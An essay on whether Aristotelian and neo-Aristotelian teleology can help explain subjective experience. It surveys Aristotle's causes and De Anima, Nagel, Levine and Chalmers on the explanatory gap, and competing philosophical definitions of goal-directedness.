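# Can purpose in nature explain subjective experience? Aristotelian and neo-Aristotelian accounts of mind

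## Purpose, physics and the problem of subjective experience

Teleology is the explanation of a thing or process by the end it serves or tends toward. "The heart beats to circulate the blood" and "she went out to buy bread" are both teleological explanations. Aristotle (384–322 BC) thought that ends belong to nature itself, not only to people with plans. Versions of his view shaped European natural philosophy until the seventeenth century, when the founders of modern physics gave it up. Some philosophers now want to revive it, or something like it, because even a complete physical description of an animal seems to leave it unclear why the animal has experiences at all. For example, it seems unclear why a burn hurts, when nerves could apparently cause the same flinch without any pain. These philosophers suggest that purpose can supply what the physical description lacks.

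### Aristotle's four causes

The Greek word translated as "cause" has a broader meaning than the English one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality* explains that a cause in Aristotle's sense is close to a type of explanation, something one can give in answer to the question "why?". In his *Physics*, Aristotle distinguished four causes, which can be illustrated with an eye. Its material cause is what it consists of, certain fluids and tissues, some of them transparent. Its formal cause is the particular organisation those tissues need to be an organ capable of sight. Its efficient cause is whatever started the change that produced it, here the animal's parents. Its final cause, "that for the sake of which", is seeing.

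These answers are compatible, and in living things three of them overlap. An eye's form and its end nearly coincide, because one cannot say what an eye is without saying what it does, and the parents that began the animal's development are themselves animals of the same form. The matter depends on the end through what Aristotle called hypothetical necessity, meaning that the end requires a certain kind of material, but the material does not bring about the end. If there is to be a saw that cuts, it has to be made of iron, and if there is to be an organ that sees, part of it has to let light through.

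The ends that matter here belong to the thing itself, unlike the purpose of a saw, which exists only because people want to cut things. Aristotle made the contrast with a bed. Antiphon, an earlier Greek thinker, had said that if someone planted a bed and the rotting wood sent up a shoot, it would grow into wood and not another bed. He concluded that the real nature of a thing is its material. Aristotle replied that human beings do produce other human beings, so the nature of a living thing is its form more than its material.

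Hennig (2009), in *The Four Causes*, explains the contrast between artefacts and animals by the source of the standards that apply to them. Whether a bed is in good order depends on what its maker or users want from it, so nothing is intrinsically wrong with a bed that collapses. An animal can be in poor condition by the standard of its own kind, which is why people call beavers healthy but not beds. On Hennig's reading, the difference is whether an account of the thing's own nature settles what is typical or successful for it. Self-movement does not make the difference, since a self-moving machine still works well or badly by its designer's standards. Building dams is characteristic of beavers, but if a cat made the same movements, there would be no way to say whether it made them well.

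None of this requires that anything in nature has intentions. "Art does not deliberate", Aristotle wrote, and he added that if the art of shipbuilding were in the wood, ships would grow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites his account of casting a bronze statue, which identifies the art of casting as the most accurate efficient cause and makes no reference to the artisan's wishes. One can still explain the mould and the pouring by the statue they lead to. Aristotle applied this model of teleology without psychology to spiders' webs and to the roots that plants grow downward for food.

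Aristotle defended such ends against a rival view, which he associated with Empedocles. On that view, rain falls because vapour cools, and it makes the corn grow but does not fall for that purpose. Front teeth might likewise come up sharp and molars broad by material necessity, and the animals whose parts happened to suit them survived while the others died out. Aristotle replied that teeth come up this way always or nearly always, so their arrangement is not a coincidence. Since things happen either by coincidence or for an end, he concluded, it must be for an end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a case for the best available explanation, not a proof, which seems right. There may also be more than the two options Aristotle assumes, since natural selection working on inherited differences looks very much like a third.

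### How purpose left physics

Seventeenth-century critics attacked final causes on other grounds. In *The Advancement of Learning* (1605), Francis Bacon objected to them on grounds of method. He argued that mixing final causes into physical inquiry gave people an excuse to stop looking for physical causes, "to the great arrest and prejudice of further discovery". Someone content to hear that eyelashes are there to protect the eye, for example, will not find out how they grow. Bacon did not deny that eyelashes protect the eye, but he assigned such explanations to metaphysics rather than physics.

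René Descartes gave a different reason in his *Meditations* (1641), which was that God's purposes are beyond human understanding, so it would be rash to build natural philosophy on guesses about them. This argument assumes that any end in nature is a designer's end. It has no obvious force against the kind of end Aristotle had in mind, which belongs to the eye itself.

Galileo and Descartes also had a positive programme, which probably damaged the old view more than either complaint did. They wanted to describe bodies in space and time mathematically, using quantities such as size, shape and motion. Colours, tastes and smells as people experience them did not fit this description, so Galileo and Descartes placed them in the perceiver's mind and left bodies only the power to produce such appearances by acting on the senses.

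In *Mind and Cosmos*, Thomas Nagel (2012) argues that for physics to begin, its founders had to "leave out or subtract subjective appearances and the human mind" from the physical world, along with human intentions and purposes. If he is right, the success of physics elsewhere is no reason to expect it to succeed with the mind. A review of the book in Commonweal similarly argues that this exclusion let the new mathematical methods be applied freely to the external world but created an obstacle for any later science of the mind.

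This history is fair about appearances but treats purposes a little too hastily. Physicists set colours aside because their mathematics could not describe them and because colours could be assigned to the mind instead. They gave up final causes because these seemed to stall inquiry, or because they lay hidden in the plans of God. The purposes on Nagel's list are also human ones, whereas for Aristotle an eye is for seeing whether or not anybody intends anything. Two ideas can go out of use in the same decades for largely unrelated reasons, so it would take a separate argument to show that bringing back purposes would help explain experience.

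### What a physical description leaves out

Nagel had stated the problem of experience almost forty years earlier. In *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974), he proposed that an organism is conscious if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism, something it is like *for the organism*. Philosophers now use "subjective experience" and "consciousness" in this sense. It covers the taste of sugar and the ache of a tooth, and does not require language or reflection.

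Bats are a useful example because they are mammals, so few people doubt that they have experience, and because most of them find their way by a sense that humans lack. They emit high-pitched shrieks and use the echoes to tell the distance, size, shape and motion of things around them. A person who imagines hanging upside down in an attic and catching insects in the mouth learns at most what it would be like for a *person* to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat. Zoologists may learn everything about the bat's brain and still be able to form only a sketchy idea of its experience.

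Nagel claims that facts about experience embody a point of view, of a type that many individuals may share, and that even forming the concept of such a fact requires being able to take up that point of view, at least roughly. His claim is not about privacy or the limits of human knowledge, and he allows that one person can know perfectly well what another is feeling. Physical facts can be understood without sharing a particular point of view. A Martian without eyes could understand lightning as an electrical discharge and miss nothing essential to it. Science usually advances in this way, as investigators describe a thing in terms that depend less and less on how it strikes human senses, and so get closer to what it really is. This method fails for experience. Setting aside the bat's point of view on its own sonar does not reveal the real nature of its experience, because the way things appear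 to the bat is what had to be explained.

Nagel concluded from this that nobody yet understands how physicalism, the view that mental states are physical states, could be true, not that it is false. A Greek philosopher before Socrates who was told that matter is energy would have been similarly unable to understand how that could be true. There might even be good evidence for physicalism. Someone who locks a caterpillar in a sealed safe and finds a butterfly there weeks later has reason to think the caterpillar became the butterfly, even without knowing how.

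Joseph Levine gave this difficulty its usual name, the "explanatory gap". In *Materialism and Qualia*, Levine (1983) compared two statements: heat is the motion of molecules, and pain is the firing of C-fibres (a type of nerve fibre). Before physicists discovered what heat is, people understood it as whatever produces certain effects, such as making mercury expand and causing sensations of warmth. Molecular motion explains how those effects come about, leaving only the question of why warmth feels as it does, which is again about experience. The firing of C-fibres likewise explains what pain does. When a sharp object breaks the skin, nerve endings fire, then the C-fibres fire, and the hand pulls back. But pain is also a feeling, and nothing about the firing of C-fibres explains why it should go with that feeling rather than another.

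One might answer that explanation has to stop somewhere, as when physicists accept the strength of gravity without deriving it from anything deeper. Levine considered this reply but found it odd that a brute fact of that kind would appear only in highly organised systems such as brains, since one would expect brute facts at the most basic level of physics. He admitted that he had no worked-out theory of when a demand for explanation is reasonable, so his answer is only suggestive. He also did not claim to have refuted materialism, because pain might be identical to a physical state even if people could not see why. According to Closer to Truth's *Levine's Explanatory Gap*, he is more doubtful in his later work that physicalism can meet the demand for explanation.

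The Australian philosopher David Chalmers, whose book *The Conscious Mind* appeared in 1996, called this the "hard problem" of consciousness. The problems he counted as easy are about how a brain performs functions such as discriminating between stimuli, controlling behaviour or producing a spoken report. They may take a century to solve, but it is clear what a solution would look like. The hard problem is to explain why performing these functions comes with any experience. *The Mind Body Problem*, an introduction published by MIT Press, treats "hard problem" as a new name for the problem that arose between Descartes and his critics in 1641.

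Chalmers's best-known argument uses the idea of a zombie, a creature that is physically identical to a living person, atom for atom, but has no subjective experience. It walks, talks and complains of toothache, but feels no pain. The argument has three steps.

1. One can conceive of a zombie clearly and without contradiction.
2. What one can clearly conceive in this way is possible.
3. If a zombie is possible, the physical facts about a person do not by themselves guarantee experience, and experience is something over and above them.

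Nagel accepts the first step of the zombie argument but resists its conclusion. In the essay he added to the fiftieth-anniversary edition of *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (2024), he agrees that no physical or functional description, however long, contradicts the absence of experience. But an incomplete concept can make a necessary connection look accidental. The temperature and pressure of a gas in a sealed vessel seem to be separate properties that happen to rise together, until one learns that both depend on the energy of the same molecules. Perhaps pain and its nerve activity are two aspects of one state for which nobody yet has a concept. Nagel had made the same argument in *Conceiving the Impossible and the Mind-Body Problem* (1998), where he wrote that the appearance of contingency "must be an illusion". So a philosopher can take the explanatory gap seriously while rejecting the dualism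 that the zombie argument supports, and the case for bringing purpose back needs only the gap.

### Two questions about pain

"Why is there pain?" can mean two things, and much of the argument about purpose depends on distinguishing them. Thomas (2018), in *Intelligibility All the Way Down*, draws attention to this distinction in Nagel's later work. When an animal has a burnt paw and certain nerves are firing, the constitutive question is why that state hurts in a body organised like the animal's. The historical question is how a universe that once contained no animals came to contain creatures in which such states occur.

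On the historical question, natural selection explains why animals recoil from damage and why the nerves that trigger recoil became common, since animals that recoil leave more offspring. But if pain is not physical, Nagel argues, an entirely physical theory of evolution leaves it unexplained, even if the evolution of those nerves was in fact enough to produce it. Raymond Tallis's review of Nagel's book, *Bringing Mind to Matter* (The New Atlantis, 2013), adds that an advantage explains why a trait persisted once it had arisen, not how it arose. For example, the ability to dematerialise in front of a predator would be a great advantage, but no animal has it.

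Tallis's point needs qualifying because it also applies to wings, which biologists can explain. They know how small bodily differences arise and what each one does. With pain, we don't know how the body is linked to the feeling. If somebody found out why C-fibres hurt when they fire, the ordinary evolutionary account of C-fibres would also be most of an account of pain, and much of the historical question would be answered.

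Answering one question does not always answer the other. Thomas notes that Nagel is drawn to panpsychism, the view that the basic constituents of matter have some form of experience, as an answer to the constitutive question, and doubts that it can explain how minds came about. Conversely, we might establish that the universe was always likely to produce creatures that suffer without learning why a firing nerve should feel like anything.

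Purpose might bear on either question. If nature tends toward the appearance of conscious life, as Nagel went on to propose, the arrival of creatures that feel pain would be less surprising. If what an animal's nerves are *for* is part of what they are, then a description in terms of matter and motion alone leaves something out. The missing part may be what connects the nerves with the pain, or it may be real but have no bearing on the pain. It is therefore an open question whether putting purpose back into nature would make experience intelligible.

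## What it means for a natural process to have a goal

A woodpecker hunting for grubs has a goal, but a pendulum swinging back to rest does not. Bedau (1992) begins *Goal-directed systems and the good* with this pair because the difference is easy to recognize but hard to explain, since both tend toward a predictable end. Anyone who hopes to explain the mind through purpose needs to explain that difference. They also need goals to be more than a convenient way of describing what physics already covers, because otherwise reintroducing goals would add nothing to physics.

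The physicist Sean Carroll explains in *Reality, Pushed From Behind* (2014) that the equations of physics determine how a system develops from its initial conditions, without reference to future goals. He allows that it may still be useful to describe large systems such as animals in terms of goals, even if the description is only approximate.

Kodaj (2023), in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, complains that people who say science abolished purpose rarely say clearly what it abolished. He looks for a definition of purpose that present-day philosophers can understand, that picks out the right cases, and that describes something "spooky", meaning something most physicalists would deny exists. Like Aristotle's ends, the goal must also belong to the thing itself and need not involve intention.

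If a growing foetus makes no plans and only resembles a planner, we still need to explain how it resembles one. This is difficult partly because of our vocabulary. The Nature Institute's *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* cites the botanist Agnes Arber's observation that people have only psychological words, such as "effort" and "urge", for the way a plant works toward an end.

### Causes from the future

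If a foetus grows in order to become a baby, the later state seems to explain the earlier ones, and the simplest way for one state to explain another is to cause it. We could therefore define a process as having a goal if its own end state causes it, backward in time. Goals of this kind would add to physics, whose equations include no goals that act from the future.

But many processes never reach their goals. Kodaj, following a 2006 essay by the philosophers John Hawthorne and Daniel Nolan, points out that an event that never happens cannot cause anything, so if goals were future causes, every process with a goal would have to succeed. Yet a foetus may die at three months in an accident unconnected with its development. It was developing toward the same end as any other foetus, even though no baby ever existed to cause that development. Tugby (2024), in *Teleology*, makes a similar point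 about a knife, which is for cutting even if it never cuts anything.

Whatever gives an unfinished process its goal must already be present in the process or its surroundings. A defender could say instead that only successful development has a goal. But then two foetuses might be exactly alike at three months, and only one would be developing toward birth if the other was going to die in a car crash the following week. Kodaj also considers whether the merely possible baby could be the cause, but he answers that what is merely possible cannot act.

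### Many routes to one end

A rat in a maze with food at the centre suggests what this present feature might be. If the rat can smell the food and there is a path from every entrance, it reaches the centre wherever it starts. Philosophers use the term "plasticity" for this ability to reach the same end state from many starting points. If someone blocks a passage, the rat finds another, and if someone puts a hurdle in its way, the rat climbs over it. They use "persistence" for this ability to correct course in the face of obstacles.

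Kodaj takes plasticity from a 1947 paper by Richard Braithwaite and persistence from a 1977 article by the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel (not Thomas Nagel). On the combined definition, a thing has the goal of reaching state G if it has a plastic and persistent disposition to reach G. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, and a thing can have one without ever displaying it. So the foetus that dies is no longer a problem, because it had the disposition even though an accident stopped it from reaching G.

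Ernest Nagel also described what happens inside such a system, as Tugby explains. A thermostat, for example, might keep a room at 20 degrees. The temperature depends partly on how much heat escapes through the window and how much the radiator gives off. Opening the window would make the room cool and stay cool if nothing else changed, and Nagel called a change of this kind a "primary variation". But the cooler air bends a metal strip in the thermostat, the strip switches on the radiator, and the room returns to 20 degrees. On this account, a system is directed toward a state if its parts compensate in this way for a range of primary variations.

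Goal-directedness comes in degrees because a system can compensate for a narrow or wide range of disturbances. A thermostat, for example, can compensate for an open window but not for a missing wall.

None of this goes beyond physics. We can say that the strip bends in order to keep the room warm, or because the air has cooled. Nagel thought the choice was largely a matter of emphasis, depending on whether we are interested in where a process ends or what starts it. Describing processes by their goals is useful because it identifies something that thermostats and rats have in common despite their different materials, but it doesn't imply that anything exists beyond the physical processes.

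The best-known counterexample is a marble in a round bowl. It comes to rest at the bottom from any starting point on the rim, so its behaviour is plastic. The philosopher of biology Justin Garson argues that it is also persistent, since it can adjust its path when it meets an obstacle. If so, the marble has a goal under this definition, which seems wrong. Kodaj replies that the marble is not persistent. If the bowl had barriers like a maze, the marble would get stuck behind one, whereas a rat would go round it.

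This reply is less decisive than Kodaj suggests. A marble can roll past a small bump, and no rat can get through a steel door, so the difference looks like one of degree. Nagel looked for a sharper difference in how the systems are built. A steam engine's governor, a device with spinning arms, keeps the engine's speed steady by controlling the steam supply. If someone disconnects the governor, its arms can turn at any speed regardless of the engine's speed, because only the machine's construction links the two. With the marble, the laws of motion link the force that displaces it to the force that brings it back. Other philosophers require negative feedback, in which some of a system's output returns as an input that restrains it, as when warmth from the radiator switches the radiator off.

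Either requirement excludes the marble. Some philosophers instead accept that the marble is goal-directed to a very low degree. The choice hardly matters to whether purpose adds anything to physics, because on all these views a rat differs from a marble only in its physical organisation.

Gravity is another awkward case. The Sun attracts the Earth wherever the Earth is, and nothing can prevent it, so attracting the Earth might seem to be the Sun's goal. Kodaj answers that nothing can shield against gravity, so the Sun overcomes every obstacle only trivially, because there are none. Electric forces do meet obstacles, but they do not get round a nonconducting barrier.

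Israel Scheffler raised a different difficulty in 1959. If a rat always defecates after eating, its behaviour is as plastic and persistent toward defecating as toward eating, so the definition seems to count a by-product as a goal. Kodaj separates the two by experiment, since a rat that is prevented from defecating after eating still finds its way to the food.

On another definition, from Charles Taylor and Larry Wright, a state occurs for the sake of an end if it tends to bring about that end *and* occurs because it tends to do so. *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation* (Koons 1998) describes things that meet this definition but have no purpose. Ice in a rock crevice keeps the crevice open, and is there because it does so. Similarly, fast water in a channel stops silt from settling, and stays fast because no silt settles to slow it down.

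Philosophers exclude the ice in several ways. Ruth Millikan appeals to what earlier instances of a trait did, which leads to the theory of selected functions, and Bedau requires that the end be good. Koons requires that a thing's ends largely support one another, and that this harmony help to explain why things of that kind exist. He also holds that a general fact, such as the fact that wings tend to produce flight, can itself be a cause. If he is right, the definition involves more than particular physical events, whereas on Millikan's version the causes are ordinary past events.

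### A law that mentions an end

Hawthorne and Nolan tried to work out what a law of nature would look like if it described things as seeking an end. Their example, as Kodaj presents it, is a rock that seeks its natural place at the centre of the Earth. The rock's end-velocity is the rate at which it approaches that place, or −d′(t) if d(t) is its distance from the centre at time t. Under the law, at any time t, the rock continues along a path on which, for some period after t, its end-velocity is greater than on any alternative path open to it. Solid objects limit which paths are open, and presumably there is also a limit on how fast the rock can speed up, since otherwise no path would be the fastest.

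The law includes the words "for some period after t" so that it compares paths only over the next short stretch. Suppose someone drops the rock down a well in which a bucket is hanging. If the rock took whichever complete path reached the centre soonest, it would swerve round the bucket, since the bucket would stop it. Real rocks fall in, and the law gives this result. If the rock could move at 5 metres per second in any direction, its end-velocity would be 5 metres per second going straight down, about 3.5 going down at 45 degrees, and roughly zero going sideways. So the rock goes straight down, into the bucket.

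The law fits falling rocks only because it excludes detours like the ones that made the rat such a clear example of a goal-seeker. If a wall stood between a rat and its food, a rat that obeyed this law would run up to the wall and stay there, because going around it would mean moving away from the food for a while.

Kodaj's own counterexample is an imaginary rock called the Moon Stone. Every five seconds, unless something restrains it, it jumps instantaneously toward the Moon. Each jump covers 99.9 per cent of the remaining distance, or all of it once the Moon is within a kilometre. Between jumps it obeys Hawthorne and Nolan's law and falls toward the centre of the Earth. If it starts on the Earth's surface, about 376,000 kilometres from the Moon's surface, the first jump leaves it some 376 kilometres away, the second less than a kilometre away, and the third, after fifteen seconds, puts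 it on the Moon.

If this stone has a goal, it is to reach the Moon. Yet for some short period after every moment in those fifteen seconds, the stone moves toward the Earth as fast as it can, so according to the law its goal is the centre of the Earth. Requiring the end-velocity to be well defined throughout would exclude the jumps, but then the stone would have no goal at all, which Kodaj thinks is also wrong. When one of his reviewers objected that such a stone is physically impossible, Kodaj replied that a definition of what goals are has to hold in every possible case, not just those that the actual laws of nature allow.

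Intuitions about jumping stones may not be very reliable, but Kodaj has a more ordinary objection that seems stronger. Many goals are not places, and a goal-seeker need not take the fastest way to reach them. A king who wants to conquer Prussia may delay his campaign to make victory more decisive. A foetus does not become a healthy baby as fast as its chemistry could allow, yet its development is no less directed.

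The law is also false of the actual world. Kodaj notes that a stone released at the International Space Station would not follow it. If the law were true, it would certainly change physics, but it is less clear that it would introduce purpose. The centre of the Earth is a place that exists now, and the law could be restated as a rule that things move toward that place by the steepest available route, much like an ordinary law of attraction.

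Some principles in physics sound purposive, such as the principle of least action, which compares whole paths between two points. In ordinary mechanics, this principle gives the same motions as equations that start from initial conditions. So being able to state a law in terms of an end does not show that the end explains anything.

### Powers directed at their effects

A piece of salt is soluble even if it never touches water. Many philosophers now think that solubility is a power, a property that consists in being able to do or undergo something. They also think that every power is directed at a particular effect, called its "manifestation". Their opponents think that properties are inert in themselves and that separate laws of nature determine what things do.

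In *Powers* (2003), George Molnar compared this directedness with that of thought. Someone can think about unicorns although there are none, and salt can be directed at dissolving even if it never dissolves. Koons went further in a 2021 article that Kodaj quotes, calling causal powers "inherently teleological". He argued that having the power to produce an effect in certain circumstances means having that effect as one of one's natural functions. If he is right, purposes exist throughout nature, in electrons as well as in animals.

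Tugby thinks Molnar's comparison goes too far, because an active power does something to bring about what it is directed at, while a belief need not. He prefers the proposal in Kroll's *Teleological Dispositions* (2017) that a disposition is a state directed at an end. Kroll takes this directedness as basic and does not explain it in other terms.

The argument for taking goal-directedness as basic comes from goals that are never reached. Scheffler described a dog trapped in a cave, pawing at a door that never opens. The dog's goal is to get out, but we cannot establish this from its behaviour alone, because it never gets out. Nor can we define its goal as what it would do if the door opened, because its goal might change at that moment. If there were a deep freeze outside, the dog might feel the cold and decide to stay, although its goal had been to get out until then. Adding "provided its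 goal does not change" would make the definition circular.

Kroll finds the same difficulty with dispositions in general. A poison is disposed to kill, but someone who takes the antidote in time survives. Saying that the poison would have killed if nothing had interfered requires an account of what counts as interference. Kroll answers that a process directed at an end would reach that end if uninterrupted, and would do so *because* it is directed at it. On this view, the end determines what counts as an interruption, so the antidote interrupts the poisoning and a fatal accident interrupts the growth of a foetus.

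Some critics complain that directedness, taken as basic, is no easier to understand than the disposition it is supposed to explain. David Armstrong found it puzzling that a power could point to something that does not exist. Tugby replies that the salt's solubility is directed at a *type* of event, dissolving, and not at any particular event. If no event of that type has ever occurred, his reply requires types to exist independently of their instances, as Plato believed. This is a substantial commitment that many other defenders of powers do not accept.

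Kodaj's main objection is that powers are too common to distinguish things with goals from things without them. An electron has the power to repel other electrons, but it does not strive to repel them, it does not produce an electric field in order to repel them, and there are no better or worse ways for it to repel them. Kodaj compares insisting on calling this repulsion purposive to using "leg" so that dogs have five.

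Tugby's account seems to meet the objection by distinguishing being end-directed from being goal-directed. The electron's charge is end-directed because it is a power for a particular kind of effect, but a system is goal-directed only if its powers are plastic and persistent, like those of a thermostat or a rat. On this account, however, which things have goals depends on persistence and plasticity, while powers explain only how a system can have a goal that it never reaches.

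Powers also make no difference to what physicists would observe, so someone can accept every result in physics without accepting the theory. An electron that repels others because of its own power moves just as it would if it repelled them because of a law of nature. The theory adds a claim about what makes the laws of physics true, and Tugby takes this as a reason to think purpose is a real and irreducible feature of the world.

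### Goals that belong to the whole

Kodaj's preferred definition adds a condition to plasticity and persistence. A thing has spooky teleology with respect to state G if it has a plastic and persistent disposition to reach G, and this disposition does not reduce to the properties of the thing's parts or of other things. A thermostat fails the added condition because its strip, switch and wiring account for what it does. Most physicalists would say the same of a rat's nose, brain and muscles. If they are wrong, the rat's tendency to find food is a basic fact about the rat as a whole.

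The added condition also suggests how a goal might explain the behaviour that leads to it. A rat's tendency to find food covers many different cases, such as starting from the north or east entrance, climbing a hurdle and going round a blocked passage. If the tendency reduces to the rat's nerves and muscles, they explain why the rat succeeds in every case. But if it does not reduce to anything, even to other properties of the rat, the only thing the cases have in common is that they end at the food. Kodaj argues that in this extreme case any full explanation of the rat's movements has to mention the goal.

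This definition, unlike plasticity and persistence alone, describes something that physics lacks, but it is hard to find anything that fits it. If an irreducible tendency affected how the rat's muscles pull, someone who knew everything about the rat's particles and their laws would sometimes mispredict its path. Biologists have not found such a case. If the tendency did not affect the particles, the particles and their laws would already account for every turn the rat takes, and there would be little reason to call the tendency irreducible.

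Kodaj leaves this to the debate about strong emergence, the idea that some wholes have properties that their parts do not determine. He thinks arguments for it are not hard to find, and he lists organisms, ecosystems, human minds and societies as candidates. Arguments about minds risk being circular. If the main reason to think that a rat's behaviour does not reduce to that of its parts is that the rat is conscious, the case for purpose depends on experience and cannot be used to explain it.

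The requirement that a thing be disposed to reach its goal also raises a difficulty. Douglas Ehring described a man called Smith whose goal is to accelerate a spaceship beyond the speed of light. Smith may be very flexible in pursuing this goal, trying one engine after another, but he is not disposed to succeed because success is physically impossible. The same case threatens the theory of powers. Tugby suggests that intentional action might involve a separate kind of goal-directedness, although he admits that this would leave the theory somewhat disunified. A definition could then be right about foetuses and thermostats without covering what people try to do.

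| A process or thing has a goal if… | What this adds to physics | Worst counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| its future end state causes it | Causes that act backward in time | A foetus that dies at three months |
| it tends to reach one end from many starting points and despite obstacles (Braithwaite, Ernest Nagel) | Nothing, since it describes a pattern in physical behaviour | A marble in a bowl |
| it occurs because it tends to produce the end (Taylor, Wright) | Nothing, unless general facts about tendencies are themselves causes | Ice that keeps open the crevice it sits in |
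| it always takes the path that approaches the end fastest over the next short period (Hawthorne and Nolan) | A new law of motion, which real stones do not follow | The Moon Stone |
| it has a power directed at the end (Molnar, Koons) | No new predictions, but a claim about what makes the laws true | An electron repelling another electron |
| it has a plastic and persistent disposition to reach the end that does not reduce to its parts or to other things (Kodaj) | Basic tendencies that belong to whole systems | Smith, whose goal is physically impossible |

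## Aristotle on the soul, the senses and awareness

Aristotle thought that whatever makes a thing alive also explains how it senses, feels and thinks. His *On the Soul* therefore covers more than the mind. The Greek word *psuchē*, usually translated as "soul", refers to whatever distinguishes a living thing from a lifeless one, so both an oak and a dog have souls.

### The soul as a set of capacities

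Aristotle defined the soul as the form of a living body, and more exactly as its "first actuality". He explained this phrase by the difference between having knowledge and using it. A sleeping geometer still knows geometry, although she is not thinking about it. Animals are also alive while they sleep, so having a soul must be more like having knowledge than using it. On this definition, to have a soul is to have a body organised so that it can feed itself, grow or see, even when it is not doing so.

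Aristotle illustrated the definition with two comparisons. If an axe were a living thing, its soul would be what makes it an axe, presumably its power to cut. Without that power it would be an axe only in name. (Real axes have no souls because they cannot start or stop their own movements.) Similarly, if an eye were an animal, its soul would be sight, and an eye that has lost its sight is no more an eye than a statue's is. Aristotle concluded that there is no point in asking whether soul and body are one, any more than whether a piece of wax and its shape are one. Menn, in *Aristotle's Definition of Soul and the Programme of the De Anima*, attributes the present popularity of *De Anima* to this idea, because it seems to offer a middle way between materialism and dualism.

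The comparison with wax is imperfect. Wax exists before anyone stamps it, and one can describe it without mentioning the stamp. But Aristotle said that a body "potentially capable of living" is one that still has its soul, so a corpse does not qualify. An animal's matter, unlike the wax, therefore seems impossible to describe fully without mentioning life. This matters when interpreters ask whether anyone could still believe his theory.

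The capacities come in an order, and in mortal creatures each requires the ones before it. Every living thing can feed itself, and plants can do little more than feed, grow and reproduce. Animals can also perceive, many of them can move about, and human beings can think. Aristotle compared the series to geometrical figures, in which a square potentially contains a triangle. He also observed that when someone cuts certain insects in two, both halves go on sensing and moving. Because he held that perception brings pleasure and pain, and that these bring desire, he inferred that both halves must have all three.

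Aristotle allowed a possible exception for the part of the soul that thinks, which might be separable from the body because it is not the actuality of any bodily organ.

### Why animals have senses

Aristotle holds that the soul is the end that the body serves, as well as the body's form and the source of its movement and growth. If the soul is the capacity to live in a certain way, and not a separate thing with its own interests, then the body serves it in the sense that roots are for feeding, eyes are for seeing, and the whole body is for living the life of an oak or a dog.

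Near the end of the treatise he used this idea to explain why animals have senses. A plant feeds where it stands, but an animal that moves about has to find its food. Without sensation it would "perish and fail to reach its end", and nature, he held, "does nothing in vain". Touch is the one sense every animal must have, because an animal that could not feel what it ran into could not take some things and avoid others. Taste is a kind of touch that detects food. Animals that travel also need sight, hearing and smell to notice things at a distance, before they run into them.

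Aristotle said that touch is necessary for an animal's being and the other senses for its well-being, although by his own account an animal that moves around also needs some of the other senses to survive. He supported the distinction by observing that a sound or colour that is too intense destroys only the ear or the eye, while extreme heat or cold kills the whole animal.

Aristotle explains the senses by their function and the animal's need for them. As Caston (2011) puts it in *Aristotle on Perceptual Content*, animals survive and flourish, to the extent that they do, because they can respond to relevant features of their environment. This explanation works well for most of the senses, but less well for the mole's eyes, which Aristotle knew were beneath its skin.

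An animal needs to tell food from other things and act on the difference. Aristotle took it for granted that an animal that does this is aware of what it detects. He came nearest to giving feeling a function of its own when he discussed taste, which he said animals have so that they can perceive what is pleasant in their food, desire it and move toward it. On this account, pleasure is useful because it gets the animal moving. But a zombie, in Chalmers's sense of a physical duplicate without experience, would also need food and would move toward the same food without enjoying it. Aristotle's argument therefore explains why it is useful for food to taste good if animals already experience tastes, but not why they experience them at all.

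### Two definitions of anger

Aristotle used anger to illustrate how a feeling is related to the body. A dialectician, who defines things by analysing concepts, would call anger a desire to return pain for pain, while a student of nature would call it a boiling of the blood around the heart. The first definition gives the form of anger and the second gives its matter.

Aristotle thought a good definition should combine form and material, and he compared defining anger with defining a house. One can define a house as a shelter against wind, rain and heat, or as stones, bricks and timber, but a complete definition describes that form in those materials for that end. Anger should likewise be defined as a certain movement of a certain kind of body, produced by a certain cause and for a certain end. This definition includes all four of his causes.

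He also offered some evidence that emotions such as anger and fear depend on the state of the body. People sometimes stay calm when something violent happens, and at other times a trivial provocation upsets them because their bodies are already tense. They can even feel terror when nothing frightening has occurred. But a dualist who thinks that mind and body act on each other could accept these cases, so the case for a single definition rests more on the comparison with the house.

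Aristotle included sensation among the states that involve the body in this way. If he meant this strictly, seeing should have a material side too, as anger has the boiling of the blood. Scholars have argued for about fifty years, mainly over whether seeing has one.

### What happens in the eye

Aristotle wrote that a sense receives "the sensible forms of things without the matter". He compared this to wax, which takes the imprint of a signet ring without taking any of the iron or gold. He thought that plants do not perceive, although the sun warms them, because they are affected by form and matter together. They also lack what he called a "mean", a balanced state between opposites such as hot and cold. An animal's organ of touch has this balance, so it can register departures from it in either direction.

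Sorabji (1974), in *Body and Soul in Aristotle*, took the reception of form to be a bodily process in which the sense organ literally takes on the quality it perceives. On his reading, when someone looks at wisteria, the jelly in the eye becomes violet, and another person could in principle see the violet there. According to Caston's *The Spirit and the Letter*, Sorabji had in mind a borrowed colour like the sea's, which comes from outside the water, rather than a colour like a dye. Sorabji thought this change in the eye was only the matter of seeing, as bricks are the matter of a house, so describing the change alone cannot explain what seeing is.

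Martha Nussbaum and Hilary Putnam defended a reading that fits well with Sorabji's. They argued that Aristotle's view resembles functionalism, the modern theory that a mental state is defined by what it does, so that different materials could realise it, just as a clock can be made of brass or plastic. As Micah Bailey describes their position, Aristotle thought that perception needs bodily processes to realise it, but that the soul does not reduce to them. If they are right, a present-day philosopher could replace Aristotle's primitive physiology with neuroscience and keep the rest of his account.

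Burnyeat (1992), in *Is an Aristotelian Philosophy of Mind Still Credible?*, denied this, arguing that no modern functionalist could share Aristotle's conception of the body. On his reading, no material change takes place in the eye when it sees violet. Seeing requires a transparent eye and light, but these are standing conditions. Once they hold, the most basic effect the colour has on the animal is "identical with an awareness of colour". No further process underlies this awareness in the way boiling blood underlies anger.

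On Burnyeat's reading, Aristotle thought of an animal's body as already the body of something that can perceive, and treated becoming aware of a colour as one of the basic ways such a body responds to the world. A functionalist, by contrast, starts with materials that could exist without a mind and tries to explain the mind by how they work together. Burnyeat concluded that we can no longer believe Aristotle's view, and can "scarcely even imagine" taking it seriously.

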